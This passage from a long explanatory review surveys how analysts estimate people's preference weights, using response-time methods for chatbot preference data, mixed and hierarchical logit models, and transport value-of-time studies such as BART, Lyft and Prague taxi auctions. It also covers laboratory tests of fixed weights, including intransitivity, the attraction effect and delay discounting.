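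Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned this into a simple way to fit the weights. They count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The average choice divided by the average decision time then equals v/a. Since v is a weighted sum of feature differences, ordinary linear regression can estimate the weights up to the common factor a.

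Their method also changes which questions are worth asking. People take longest over finely balanced questions and answer them least reliably, so an analyst who records response times may learn more from easy questions in a fixed amount of time. Li and colleagues fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated further answers from the fitted models. In all three datasets, with a fixed time budget, the program that used response times misidentified the person's favourite option less often than those that used choices alone. The simulated people had realistic weights and speeds but followed the drift-diffusion model exactly. Real people may also answer slowly because a question is long or they are interrupted, and Li and colleagues warn that times from online workers may be unreliable for this reason.

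*ResponseRank* (2025) cites work on real choice tasks in which response times improved predictions of new choices. Response times take almost no effort to record, and Echenique, Fallah and Jordan note that many experiments that weren't about timing have stored them.

### When people have different weights

Analysts often pool answers from many people and fit a single set of weights, which can badly misrepresent those people's preferences. Suppose 70% of travellers prefer the bus to the taxi by 1 point and the other 30% prefer the taxi by 4. The taxi is ahead by 0.5 points on average, but the logit rule gives the bus 52% of all choices, because each person makes one choice per question however strong their preference. An analyst who fits one set of weights to the pooled answers would conclude that the bus is ahead by 0.07 points.

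Pooling distorts ratios of weights too. Suppose half of all travellers have a waiting weight of −0.05 and half −0.25, while all have a riding weight of −0.10. The average waiting multiplier is 1.5. If the analyst asks about differences of 20 minutes of waiting, 86% of answers favour the shorter wait, and a single logit model fitted to them gives a waiting weight of −0.092. The estimated multiplier is then 0.92, which would imply that people mind waiting slightly less than riding.

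Economists' usual remedy is the *mixed logit* model. It assumes that weights vary across the population according to some distribution, often a bell curve, and computes the chance of an answer by averaging the logit probability over that distribution:

P(answer) = average over w of 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)).

The analyst then estimates the distribution's mean and spread instead of one set of weights. A variant, the *latent class* model, assumes that people fall into a few groups, each with its own weights, like the two groups of travellers here. Mixed logit also reduces the red bus/blue bus problem, because people who dislike one bus will tend to dislike the other.

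This works only if the differences show up in the data. With the two groups of travellers, questions about 3 minutes of waiting give a pooled weight of −0.147 and questions about 20 minutes give −0.092. A mixed logit can explain this drop in size as a spread of tastes, but people who all share the same weights and sometimes answer at random produce a similar drop. Several answers from each person help to separate the two explanations, because someone who strongly dislikes waiting will show it repeatedly, whereas a random lapse in one answer doesn't predict the next.

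A *hierarchical* model estimates weights for each individual. It treats everyone's weights as draws from a common distribution and estimates the individuals and the distribution together, so the estimates for people with few answers also draw on other people's answers. Suppose the population's waiting weights average −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one person's answers alone give an estimate of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.10. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate for that person is −0.17. With sixteen times as many answers, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the estimate moves to −0.23. This gives a robot a reasonable starting point with a new user, but someone with very unusual tastes has to answer more questions before the estimates reflect those tastes.

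Fitting a hierarchical model requires knowing which answers came from the same person, but the datasets used to train chatbots often don't record this or have only a few answers from each person. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that response times can make up for this missing information. A fast answer signals a strong preference, so the analyst can give it more weight in the average. They derived the exact weighting that makes the average correct for any mix of people, even if each person answers only once. The weighting depends on the decision threshold, which they estimate mainly from the fastest responses. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to a new person from example answers, but that adding response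 times removes this obstacle.

Echenique and colleagues ran simulations with four kinds of variation in people's weights. Adding more answers eventually stopped reducing the error of the ordinary pooled fit, but kept reducing the error of their response-time method. They then tested both methods on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They averaged the weights fitted to each person separately and measured how well each method recovered the direction of that average from a pooled sample of anonymous answers. The pooled logit fit levelled off at a cosine similarity of about 0.993 to 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match, while the response-time method reached 0.998 with 5,000 answers.

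As angles, these are errors of roughly 6.5 and 3.6 degrees, so the ordinary method was already close in this case, which had only two features. The response-time method also assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold. A cautious person who takes a long time over every question will look like someone who doesn't much care, and their preferences will count for less in the average than they should.

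## Surveys, field experiments and travel records on time and waiting

A simulated respondent's weights are known, but a real traveller's are not, so transport economists can't check their estimates against the true values. Instead, they have forecast what people would do and then counted how many did it, compared what people say with what they do, and randomly varied waits and prices.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

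McFadden's team predicted demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new railway, before it opened. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) describes how the team surveyed travellers in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and interviewed that group again in 1975, when the trains were running. The official forecast, based loosely on a gravity model, was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

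| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |

The BART figure is much more accurate than the rest of the table, but McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated the share of commuters who would use public transport (21.2% predicted, 18.4% actual) and underestimated BART's share of those users (30% predicted, 34% actual), and the two errors almost exactly cancelled.

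According to McFadden, the team overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so it underrated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also overestimated how many people would use buses once BART was running. The red bus/blue bus problem may have contributed to this second mistake. A train is more like a bus than like a car, but the plain logit rule doesn't allow for this, so it would predict too many people on buses and too few in cars, as the team's forecast did. Too small a penalty on walking could produce the same pattern, and McFadden doesn't say which contributed more to the error.

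Even so, the model's worst error was 4.1 points, while the official forecast missed BART's share by almost 9 points. A forecast like this tests the weights, the list of features and the choice rule together. Its success is good evidence that the combination was useful for planning, but it can't show that any one part was right.

McFadden also concluded that people respond more to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as a car losing value. A model with a single weight on dollars can't represent this difference, but an analyst can enter the two kinds of cost as separate features.

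### Asking people and watching them

Economists call choices people actually make *revealed preference* and choices they say they would make *stated preference*. The early travel models used revealed preference. According to Wardman's *Valuing convenience in public transport* (2014), researchers borrowed stated-preference methods from market research in the late 1970s, and these have been the main source of values for travel time since the 1990s.

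In a stated-preference survey, the analyst chooses the trade-offs that respondents face. One question might offer a trip with 10 fewer minutes of waiting for an extra $2, and the next might offer 5 fewer minutes for the same price. The analyst can therefore vary each feature separately and include services that don't exist. But respondents don't actually pay or wait, so they may overstate how much they want a faster service in the hope of getting one, or forget constraints that would limit their choices on a real trip.

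Travel records don't have these problems, but they only cover the trade-offs that the city happens to offer. If every fast route is also expensive, the analyst can learn little about time and money separately. The analyst must also guess which options the traveller knew about and what they expected from each. For example, a passenger might have expected a 15-minute wait where the timetable shows 8.

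Both kinds of data usually go into the same sort of model. Planners often express its weighted sum in money and call it the *generalised cost*. With only riding, waiting and a fare, it is

cost = fare + λ × (riding minutes + m × waiting minutes),

where λ is the value of a riding minute and m is the waiting multiplier. For the traveller in the running example, λ is $0.20 and m is 1.5, so the bus has a generalised cost of $9.00 and the taxi $9.60. Wardman's full version adds terms for walking, delays, crowding and changes of vehicle. Because m compares two kinds of minute, planners can carry it from one country to another more easily than a value in euros or yen.

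### How much worse is waiting than riding?

For decades the standard assumption was that a minute of waiting is twice as bad as a minute of riding, a convention Wardman traces to a British government note from 1970. It never became universal. In 2014 the official multiplier for waiting on non-business trips was 2.5 in the United Kingdom, 2 for local trips in the United States, 1.5 in France and 1.4 in Australia. Germany, Chile and the Netherlands counted every door-to-door minute equally when they assessed projects.

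Wardman, Murphy and Ojeda-Cabral (2026), in *Value of time multipliers for walk time, wait time, service headway*, collected 2,872 multipliers for waiting, walking, congested driving, late arrival and several other features. These came from 606 studies in 52 countries, covering the years 1963 to 2023. Many of the multipliers differed between revealed-preference and stated-preference data, and the revealed-preference figure was almost always larger. For both walking and waiting, the evidence supports replacing the multiplier of 2 with 1.75 if planners rely mainly on revealed preference, or 1.5 if mainly on stated preference.

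Earlier reviews that Wardman summarises had found a wider gap in the raw averages.

| Waiting multiplier | Revealed preference | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| British studies, reviewed in 2011 | 2.32 | 1.43 |
| European studies, reviewed in 2013 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Worldwide evidence, 2026 (walking and waiting) | 1.75 | 1.50 |

The first two rows are simple averages over very different studies, while the last comes from a statistical model that accounts for some of those differences. Wardman used a similar model on the European data and estimated a revealed-preference multiplier for waiting of 1.80 for a 5-kilometre commute in 2011, well below the raw average of 2.22. Wardman also found that multipliers had been falling by about 1% a year. Where the 2026 collection shows trends, they are also downward.

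#### Why the two kinds of data disagree

Noise that shrank all the survey weights together would leave the multiplier unchanged, so something must affect waiting in particular. Wardman suggests that walks and waits are hard to present realistically in surveys. A review of Australian and New Zealand studies makes a similar point about walking, saying that respondents find it hard to imagine their usual bus stop being somewhere else.

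The two methods may also measure different things. "Wait: 10 minutes" in a questionnaire describes a wait of known length, with no rain and no doubt about whether the bus is coming. Real waits often involve both rain and doubt. Unless the analyst records these as separate features, the weight on waiting will include their effect, as it included the effect of the cold in the bus-shelter example. The survey figure would then be closer to the weight on waiting alone, and the travel-record figure closer to the combined weight on waiting and whatever usually accompanies it.

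Which weight is more useful depends on the decision. Running more buses would cut ordinary waiting time, along with the rain and worry that come with it, so the higher weight fits better. Installing screens that show when the next bus will arrive would remove the worry but leave the waits the same length. Neither weight can be used to value that change unless the data separate worry from time spent waiting.

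Even this small gap can reverse a decision. Suppose that merging two bus routes would cut the average wait by 5 minutes and lengthen the ride by 8. With a multiplier of 1.5, the shorter wait is worth 7.5 riding minutes, so passengers lose slightly. With 1.75, it is worth 8.75, so they gain. Asking more people the same survey questions would make the estimate of 1.5 more precise but no closer to 1.75. An analyst who wants to forecast behaviour from survey weights therefore needs to check them against some record of real choices.

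### Lyft's random waits and prices

Ordinary travel records are also hard to interpret when something unrecorded affects demand. On a wet Friday evening, more people want a car, so prices and waits both go up. An analyst with no record of the weather would see people buying more rides when waits are long and prices are high, and would underestimate how much they dislike waiting and paying.

Random assignment solves this problem. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) analysed two experiments that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran in 13 US cities in 2015–16 and 2017. When customers opened the app, they saw a price and a wait and could request the ride or leave. Lyft varied the prices at random and gave some customers the normal wait and others a wait at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer. The data cover 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions.

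A 1% higher price reduced demand by about 0.59%, while a 1% longer wait reduced it by only 0.043%. These percentages are *elasticities*. To turn them into a value of time, Goldszmidt and colleagues assume that nobody cares about the wait for a ride they don't take. A longer wait is then as bad as whatever price rise would put off the same number of customers. In terms of elasticities,

value of a minute = (wait elasticity / price elasticity) × (price / wait).

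The University of Chicago's *For Lyft users, time is money* gives the average price as $13.83 and the average wait as 3.08 minutes. Substituting these values gives (0.043 / 0.59) × (13.83 / 3.08), or about $0.33 a minute. This is about $19.60 an hour, close to the published estimate of $19.38, which has a standard error of $1.39. The published estimate is about equal to the median after-tax wage in the cities studied.

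In the experiment, both the wait elasticity and the value of a minute were larger for longer waits, so the penalty for waiting curves upwards. If demand depended on price and waiting only through the plain weighted sum w₁ × price + w₂ × wait, the value of a minute would always be w₂/w₁. A weighted sum could still describe the experiment's result with an extra feature such as the wait squared. The hourly figure is an extrapolation, because the experiment added only a few minutes to waits that averaged about three minutes.

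The value of time also varied with the circumstances. It was 50% higher during commuting peaks than off-peak, 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs, and 10% higher on weekdays than at weekends. It was also about 15% higher in rain and about 20% higher in snow. Lyft didn't randomly assign people to these conditions, so the differences may partly reflect who was using the app. For example, people who open it at 8 a.m. may weight time differently throughout the day from those who open it at 2 p.m.

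Goldszmidt and colleagues argue that the US government undervalues travel time, since its guidelines imply at most $14.20 an hour. Their argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that a minute of waiting is as bad as a minute in the car. Research on multipliers suggests that waiting is worse. If waiting for a Lyft were 1.5 times as bad as riding in one, an hour of riding would be worth $12.92, which is within the government's range. But Lyft customers can often wait indoors and carry on with what they were doing, so a multiplier from bus stops may not apply to them. For this reason, Goldszmidt and colleagues suggest that their figure could be a lower bound for time stuck in traffic. An experiment would have to randomise the price, the wait and the time in the car to settle the question, and they knew of none that had.

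### Prague's taxi auctions

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, estimated separate weights for individual people, using records from Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague. When a customer requests a ride, Liftago asks nearby taxi drivers, usually four, to bid for it. The customer sees the price, wait, car type and driver rating for each bid, and can accept one or reject them all. In 58% to 70% of auctions, depending on the time of day, the customer could get a shorter wait by paying more.

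The data contain 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids from September 2016 to June 2018. Because the app identifies its customers, the researchers could follow the same person through many choices. They gave customer i, considering bid j for request r, the utility

uᵢⱼᵣ = βʷᵢᵣ wⱼ + βˢ wⱼ² + βᵖᵢᵣ bⱼ + βˣ · xⱼ + ξᵣ + εᵢⱼᵣ.

Here w is the wait, b is the price, and x is a list of other features such as the car model, the length of the trip, the rainfall and nearby public transport. ξ stands for local conditions missing from the data, such as a big sports event. The last term is the usual random one, so the choice follows the logit rule. Rejecting every bid has a utility of zero.

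The equation is a weighted sum of listed features plus the two unobserved terms, and the estimated weight on the squared wait was so small that Buchholz and colleagues ignore it when they calculate the value of time. The big departure from a plain weighted sum is in the subscripts on the weights. The weight on waiting is itself a sum of four parts:

βʷᵢᵣ = person + pickup place + destination + time of day.

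The model divides the day into five blocks. The weight on price has one part that varies by person and another that depends on whether the request falls in working hours, partly because an employer may pay for daytime trips. The personal parts follow a bell curve across the population, which makes the model a mixed logit.

The weight should include both the pickup point and the destination because someone who waits an extra minute spends it at the first instead of the second. The value of a shorter wait therefore depends on what they could be doing in each place. Even for the same person, a minute outside a dull office party can have a different weight from a minute outside their own front door.

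Liftago didn't randomise its prices, and drivers might bid more when they know demand is high, such as just after a concert. Buchholz and colleagues therefore used the fact that some drivers habitually bid more than others. A quarter of drivers average at least $1.90 more per trip than the cheapest quarter. Which drivers receive a request depends mostly on who is nearby, so it is close to random from the customer's point of view. The researchers predicted each bid from the driver's usual level, averaged the differences between actual and predicted bids within each request, and used that average as a measure of local demand. This method is less secure than Lyft's randomisation because it works only if the average captures whatever drivers know about demand.

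The average value of time was $13.21 an hour. Among customers ranked by their relative sensitivity to waits and prices, the top quarter valued time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Time of day and location mattered, but most of the variation came from lasting differences between people that no recorded feature explained.

Companies can also use such estimates to set prices. Buchholz and colleagues simulated a platform that bases each customer's price on their past choices, and compared it with one that ignores individual histories. Personalised prices left 62.5% of customers better off, but the platform charged the least price-sensitive customers more, and customers as a group were slightly worse off.

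The two ride-hailing studies differ on whether the penalty for waiting rises linearly with the wait. Lyft's customers became more sensitive as waits grew, while the Prague estimates are almost linear. The Lyft evidence on this point is stronger because the experiment added the extra minutes at random. But Lyft customers were deciding whether to ride at all, and Prague customers were mostly choosing among bids, so the shape of the penalty could also differ between the two decisions.

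### A year of Tokyo commutes

Phone location records can show how people choose among existing routes without a survey or an experiment. The Tokyo study by Zheng and colleagues fits weights to recorded routes, as the study of Pittsburgh's taxi drivers did, but for far more people. It gives each rail route the cost

E = ω₁ × time + ω₂ × log(distance) + ω₃ × peak + ω₄ × transfers + ω₅ × log(capacity 1) + ω₆ × log(capacity 2),

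and makes the chance of choosing a route proportional to exp(−βE). "Peak" is 1 for departures between 7 and 10 a.m. and 0 otherwise, and the capacities are the largest hourly crowds at the first and second stations where the commuter changes trains. The logarithms bend two kinds of feature, but the model is still a weighted sum. Waiting is part of the door-to-door time, so it has no weight of its own, and nor does the fare.

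Zheng and colleagues found that the weights were stable over 2023. The stability is clearer for transfers, whose weight ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, than for time, whose weight ranged from 0.04 in October to 0.13 in June. The confidence intervals overlap, so the threefold difference in the time weight may be noise.

A model with one set of weights for the whole city correctly predicted the route commuters took 55.8% of the time in April. Zheng and colleagues compare this with 16.7%, the success rate of guessing among six routes, but most commuters had fewer than six. The log-likelihoods they report imply that if each commuter's available routes were equally likely, the chosen route would typically have a probability of 26%. The fitted model raises that to 35%. It tends to rank routes correctly but underestimate the share of commuters who take the most popular one. Between Musashi-Shinjō and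 Shinjuku, for example, 53% of the 60 commuters recorded in April took the most popular route, and the model predicted 32%.

Fitting separate weights for each pair of home and work areas raised the median success rate to 71.0%. Adding weights never worsens the best fit to the same data, so some of the improvement may be overfitting. In the separate fits, the weight on time had the wrong sign for a sizeable minority of pairs, as if commuters preferred slower trains.

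Zheng and colleagues don't think these commuters enjoy long journeys. The affected trips were longer, with a median of 42 minutes instead of 31, and involved more transfers. People on such trips may choose a slow local train because they can get a seat, or a longer route because its connections are more reliable. The model doesn't include seats or reliability, so it attributes the benefits of both to the extra minutes. As with the bus shelter, it would therefore fail to predict that commuters would switch to the fast trains if the railway added seats to them.

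They also estimate that one transfer is as bad as about 7 extra minutes, by dividing the weight on transfers by the weight on time. But they had rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 before fitting the model, so the ratio compares the full range of transfers with the full range of travel times, and isn't in minutes unless it is converted back.

### The same fare in three formats

A 10-franc ticket costs the same with 20% off as with 2 francs off, so a weighted sum must give both offers the same score. Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel (2026), in *Does fare communication format matter?*, tested whether the wording affects choices among 1,082 Swiss public transport users. Each answered up to eight hypothetical questions based on their recent trips. The questions offered two alternatives with different departure times, durations, prices and types of train, or the option of not using public transport.

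The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see prices in Swiss francs. A quarter saw the difference from their usual fare in francs, such as "CHF 3.50 cheaper", and the other quarter saw the difference as a percentage. The basic model was a plain weighted sum with the usual random term,

Uᵢⱼ = β_price × pᵢⱼ + β_time × tᵢⱼ + γ · xᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where p is the fare in francs whatever format the person saw, t is the travel time in minutes, and x contains the number of transfers and the types of train or bus.

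On average, the price format had no detectable effect on the weight people gave to price. That weight was −0.095 for people who saw francs, and the other formats changed it by an estimated −0.004 and +0.011 or so, both smaller than their standard errors. With a time weight of −0.035 per minute, respondents would pay about 22 francs to save an hour.

The value of time differed between cheap and expensive trips, which the average does not show. Wallimann and colleagues split the trips at the median fare of 11.93 francs and combined the two formats that used francs, which had given similar results. The values of time in the table are the model's time weight, −0.0355, divided by each price weight.

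| Trip and price format | Price weight per franc | Implied value of time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper trips, francs | −0.214 | CHF 10 |
| Cheaper trips, percentages | −0.304 | CHF 7 |
| More expensive trips, francs | −0.081 | CHF 26 |
| More expensive trips, percentages | −0.070 | CHF 30 |

Showing price differences as percentages made people about 40% more sensitive to price on cheaper trips. A two-franc difference on a five-franc ticket looks larger when it is described as "40% more expensive". The interaction had a p-value of 0.007, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

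The difference between cheap and expensive trips is larger still. A franc mattered 2.6 times as much on the cheaper trips. People may judge a price difference relative to the fare, in which case the logarithm of the price would be a better feature than the price itself. The model also gives a minute the same weight on every trip. Cheap trips are probably shorter, so if saving a minute matters more on short journeys, the table's value of time for them is too low.

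The final model lets the price weight depend on how far apart the two offered prices are. For people who saw percentages, it changes the price weight by

−0.0175 − 0.0932 × cheap + 0.0915 × (gap − 0.42),

where "cheap" is 1 for the cheaper trips and 0 otherwise, and the gap is the difference between the two prices divided by their average. This is a real break with the weighted-sum model, because the weight on one option's price now depends on the price of the other. Percentages made people more sensitive to small gaps and less sensitive to large ones. Wallimann and colleagues put the turning point at a discount of about 47%. By their own formula, however, that applies only to the more expensive trips. For the cheaper ones, the turning point is near 90%, so percentages increase price sensitivity at almost any discount an operator would offer.

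All of these choices were hypothetical, and 11% of respondents picked the same option in every question, although leaving them out hardly changed the results. The random assignment does establish that the wording of a survey can change the weights estimated from it, at least for cheap trips, so the same traveller could appear to value time differently in two versions of the questionnaire.

### What the designs agree on

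The Lyft and Prague studies estimate the monetary value of waiting time but don't compare it with the value of riding time. The Tokyo and Swiss studies have no separate feature for waiting, so they provide no evidence for or against the multiplier.

| Evidence | Where the differences in waiting come from | Average weight on waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys (Wardman and colleagues) | Hypothetical choices | 1.5 times riding |
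| Travel records (Wardman and colleagues) | Real services | 1.75 times riding |
| Lyft (Goldszmidt and colleagues) | Random assignment | 32 cents a minute |
| Prague (Buchholz and colleagues) | Competing bids | 22 cents a minute |

In all four kinds of evidence, people on average dislike waiting and will give something up to avoid it. The two prices are of the same order of magnitude, though they come from countries with different wages and studies with different methods. Waiting is worse than riding in both surveys and travel records, and their multipliers differ by about a sixth. An analyst with no local data could reasonably start by weighting a minute of waiting at 1.5 to 1.75 times a minute of riding.

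The conditions of the wait can affect the waiting multiplier more than the method used to estimate it. Transport for London multiplies waiting time by 2.5 on an uncrowded platform and by 4 once there are two or more people per square metre. Wardman notes that the evidence behind these figures isn't clear, but an Australian estimate rises even more steeply, from 1.9 on an almost empty platform to 5.5 on the most crowded. In a study of actual route choices on the London and Santiago metros, the multiplier varied with the time of day and the purpose of the trip, from 1.59 to 2.26 in London and from 1.53 to 1.99 in Santiago. An analyst can account for crowding and trip purpose by adding features to the model.

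Differences between people are harder to handle in this way, because Buchholz and colleagues found that most of them aren't explained by anything in the records. The Prague results also suggest that part of Lyft's 50% rush-hour premium may reflect who travels at rush hour rather than a change in the same person's weights. Lyft's comparison of peak and off-peak sessions can't separate the two.

Suppose one customer would pay 10 cents to wait a minute less and another would pay 35 cents, roughly the ratio between the bottom and top quarters in Prague. If a taxi that comes 10 minutes sooner costs $2.25 more, the first customer would lose $1.25 by accepting it and the second would gain $1.25. A model that used the average value of 22.5 cents for both would predict that they are indifferent. It could get the total number of acceptances right while being wrong about both customers, and a machine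 that used the average weights to book their taxis would have no basis for treating them differently.

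## Laboratory tests of fixed weights

Records from an app can show that customers differ, but they rarely show whether one customer's weights stay the same, because the price, the wait, the weather and the rival bids all change between requests. Experimenters can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, which has let them test whether people's weights depend on the other options, whether people add up money and delay at all, whether they judge part of a trajectory by its summed reward, and whether they give the same answers from day to day.

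### When the other options matter

In a weighted-sum model, an option's total doesn't depend on the alternatives, so preferences can't go in a circle. If A has a higher total than B, and B than C, then A has a higher total than C. The logit rule also determines how often someone picks A over C, given how often they pick A over B and B over C. If both of those rates are 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case and multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the rule predicts that the person will pick A over C 69% of the time.

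In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's preferences could be circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chance as a shaded slice of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky selected eight of 18 students because they had shown signs of circular preferences in a first session, and asked them about each pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to choose the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they came from opposite ends of the series.

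A bus passenger who ignores differences of less than three minutes would do the same thing. Suppose three buses have waits of 4, 6 and 8 minutes and fares of $2.50, $2.25 and $2.00. The passenger prefers the second bus to the first and the third to the second, because each is cheaper and the extra two minutes seem trivial. But they prefer the first to the third, because they notice an extra four minutes. No weights can reproduce these choices, even with curved features, because any single score per bus would rank the three in a consistent order.

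Tversky's result shows that circular choices are possible, but he had selected people who seemed prone to them. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and found that only one of the eight students departed from a consistent order by more than chance could explain. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested 18 new people. Nearly all of their answers fitted a model in which a person has a consistent ranking at any moment, but the ranking can change. For example, someone who ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This model keeps the assumption that people rank options consistently at each moment, but drops the assumption that the weights behind the ranking are fixed.

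In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported a different problem, now called the *attraction effect*. Suppose we add a second bus to the running example, with the same fare and ride as the first but a 14-minute wait. Its total is −5.1, and the logit rule gives it 24% of trips and cuts the first bus's share from 57% to 44%. But in hypothetical choices between products such as cars, restaurants and beers, Huber, Payne and Puto found that adding such an inferior option could raise the share of the option that beat it. Nested and mixed logit can't produce that rise, because in any model where each option has its own total and random term, a new option can only take choices away from the others.

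The effect has been hard to reproduce. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it appeared when numbers described every feature, but often vanished or reversed when people could see or experience even one feature. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it, of which 11 gave a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people have to notice that one option is plainly worse than another, and must not already have a firm preference between the main two. Those conditions may be uncommon in shops, which have little reason to stock a plainly worse product. Surveys and comparison queries that list features as numbers are closer to the original experiments, though a query with only two options cannot include a decoy.

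### Money now or later

A plain weighted sum charges the same number of dollars for each day of delay, whatever the amount at stake. The standard theory of waiting for a reward, called *discounting*, multiplies instead:

value = u(x) × D(t),

where u(x) is the worth of the amount x and D(t) is a fraction that shrinks as the delay t grows. If D falls by 1% a day, a day's wait takes about 10 cents off the value of $10 and $10 off the value of $1,000.

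In *exponential* discounting, D falls by the same percentage every day, so delaying both options equally never changes which one a person prefers. But people often take $100 today over $110 tomorrow and yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Hyperbolic* discounting allows this switch by setting D = 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days. With k = 0.2, tomorrow's $110 is worth about $92 today, so the person takes the $100. The $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 today and the $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so the person prefers the $110.

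Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, dropped the discount function altogether. In their model, people compare the two options on money and on time, by subtraction and as a proportion, and add up the results. The chance of choosing the later option is the logistic function of

w₀ + w₁(x₂ − x₁) + w₂(x₂ − x₁)/x̄ + w₃(t₂ − t₁) + w₄(t₂ − t₁)/t̄,

where option 2 is the later one, and x̄ and t̄ are the averages of the two amounts and the two delays. They called it the intertemporal choice heuristic, or ITCH. In their worked example w₀ is zero, both money weights are 0.1 and both time weights are −0.1.

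| Choice | Money gap | Proportional money gap | Days' gap | Proportional time gap | Chance of choosing later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 today or $20 tomorrow | 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 68% |
| $10 in 10 days or $20 in 11 | 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.10 | 72% |
| $100 today or $200 tomorrow | 100 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | over 99% |

Two common findings follow from fixed weights: people are more patient when both rewards are further away (second row) and when the stakes are higher (third row).

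ITCH is still not a weighted-sum model in the sense used for buses and taxis, because its proportional features depend on both options together. Any delay that starts today has a proportional gap of 2, whether it lasts a day or a year. A delay from today to day 20 therefore has a gap of 2, but splitting it into two choices, from today to day 10 and from day 10 to day 20, gives gaps of 2 and 0.67. The total penalty for waiting thus depends on how someone divides up the time. Ericson and colleagues consider this a strength of the model, since earlier experiments had found that people behave this way.

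To compare the models, Ericson and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each 25 hypothetical choices. They randomly assigned people to one of five wordings, such as "$5 today or $10 in 4 weeks" and "$5 today or $5 plus an additional 100% in 4 weeks". They fitted each model to a random 75% of the data, tested it on the other 25%, and repeated this 100 times. Under all five wordings, ITCH and two similar models predicted choices better than three discounting models, including exponential and hyperbolic, and ITCH did best. Its weights had a similar pattern across the wordings, but the proportional money gap counted for relatively more when the wording used percentages, much as the fare format changed the price weights of some Swiss passengers.

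#### How the ranking was overturned

Wulff and van den Bos (2018) reanalysed the same data in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*. They were suspicious of the result because the discounting models had done no better than a baseline model and barely better than chance, which would cast doubt on hundreds of earlier studies. They traced the result to choices in the analysis.

Ericson and colleagues fitted the models by maximum likelihood but scored them by the average absolute difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. This measure can favour overconfident models. If people choose the later reward 70% of the time, a model that correctly predicts 70% has an average error of 0.42, while one that wrongly predicts 95% has an error of only 0.32. Log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice, is lower for the correct model (0.61)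 than for the overconfident one (0.93).

They also fitted the models to each person separately, which greatly improved every model's predictions, and they gave the discounting models a different choice rule. With the new rule, discounting performed about as well as its best rival on the original measure of error. With log-loss and separate fits for each person, all the adjusted discounting models outperformed their rivals.

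Their new choice rule makes the odds depend on the ratio of the two discounted values, raised to a power θ. If D(t) is e^(−kt) and the worth of money is proportional to the amount, the logarithm of the odds is

θ(log x₂ − log x₁) − θk(t₂ − t₁).

This is a weighted sum of two features, the logarithm of the money and the number of days. An exponential discounter who follows this choice rule therefore also fits the weighted-sum model, and each option again has its own total. The hyperbolic version also becomes a sum, of log x and −log(1 + kt), but k is a parameter within the second feature rather than a weight. The two sides disagree more about how people perceive amounts and delays than about whether people add or multiply them.

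The data can't establish which features are right. Wulff and van den Bos point out that amounts up to $101,000 and delays of at most six weeks are a poor range for distinguishing the models, and that 25 answers are few for fitting one person's weights. ITCH or a related model was the best fit for a substantial minority of people. Wulff and van den Bos add that discounting may predict choices well but still describe the underlying mental process badly.

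Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) present evidence that extreme short-run impatience and hyperbolic discounting over money come mainly from the complexity of the problem rather than from unusual preferences. If so, an analyst who adds features to match every anomaly is partly modelling people's difficulty with the arithmetic, and the fitted weights would be a poor guide to what people want.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that apparent anomalies can be sensible responses to features an experimenter left out. For example, people seem to discount losses less than gains. Suppose someone discounts at 5% a day but also dreads a coming loss, and each day of dread is as bad as 2.5% of the loss. Without dread, a $100 loss due in 20 days would be as bad as losing $37 today. With dread, it would be as bad as losing $68 today, so the person seems to discount losses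 much less, though their discount rate hasn't changed. If the dread were 7.5% a day, they would rather pay at once. An experiment would have to measure dread separately to show that it is the actual reason.

### Judging part of a trajectory

Comparison queries often show short clips instead of whole trips. People are usually assumed to prefer the clip with the higher *summed reward*, the total collected during the clip, but this assumption can fail when a clip ends too early. If a clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, its summed reward includes no penalty for the crash, yet few viewers would approve of it.

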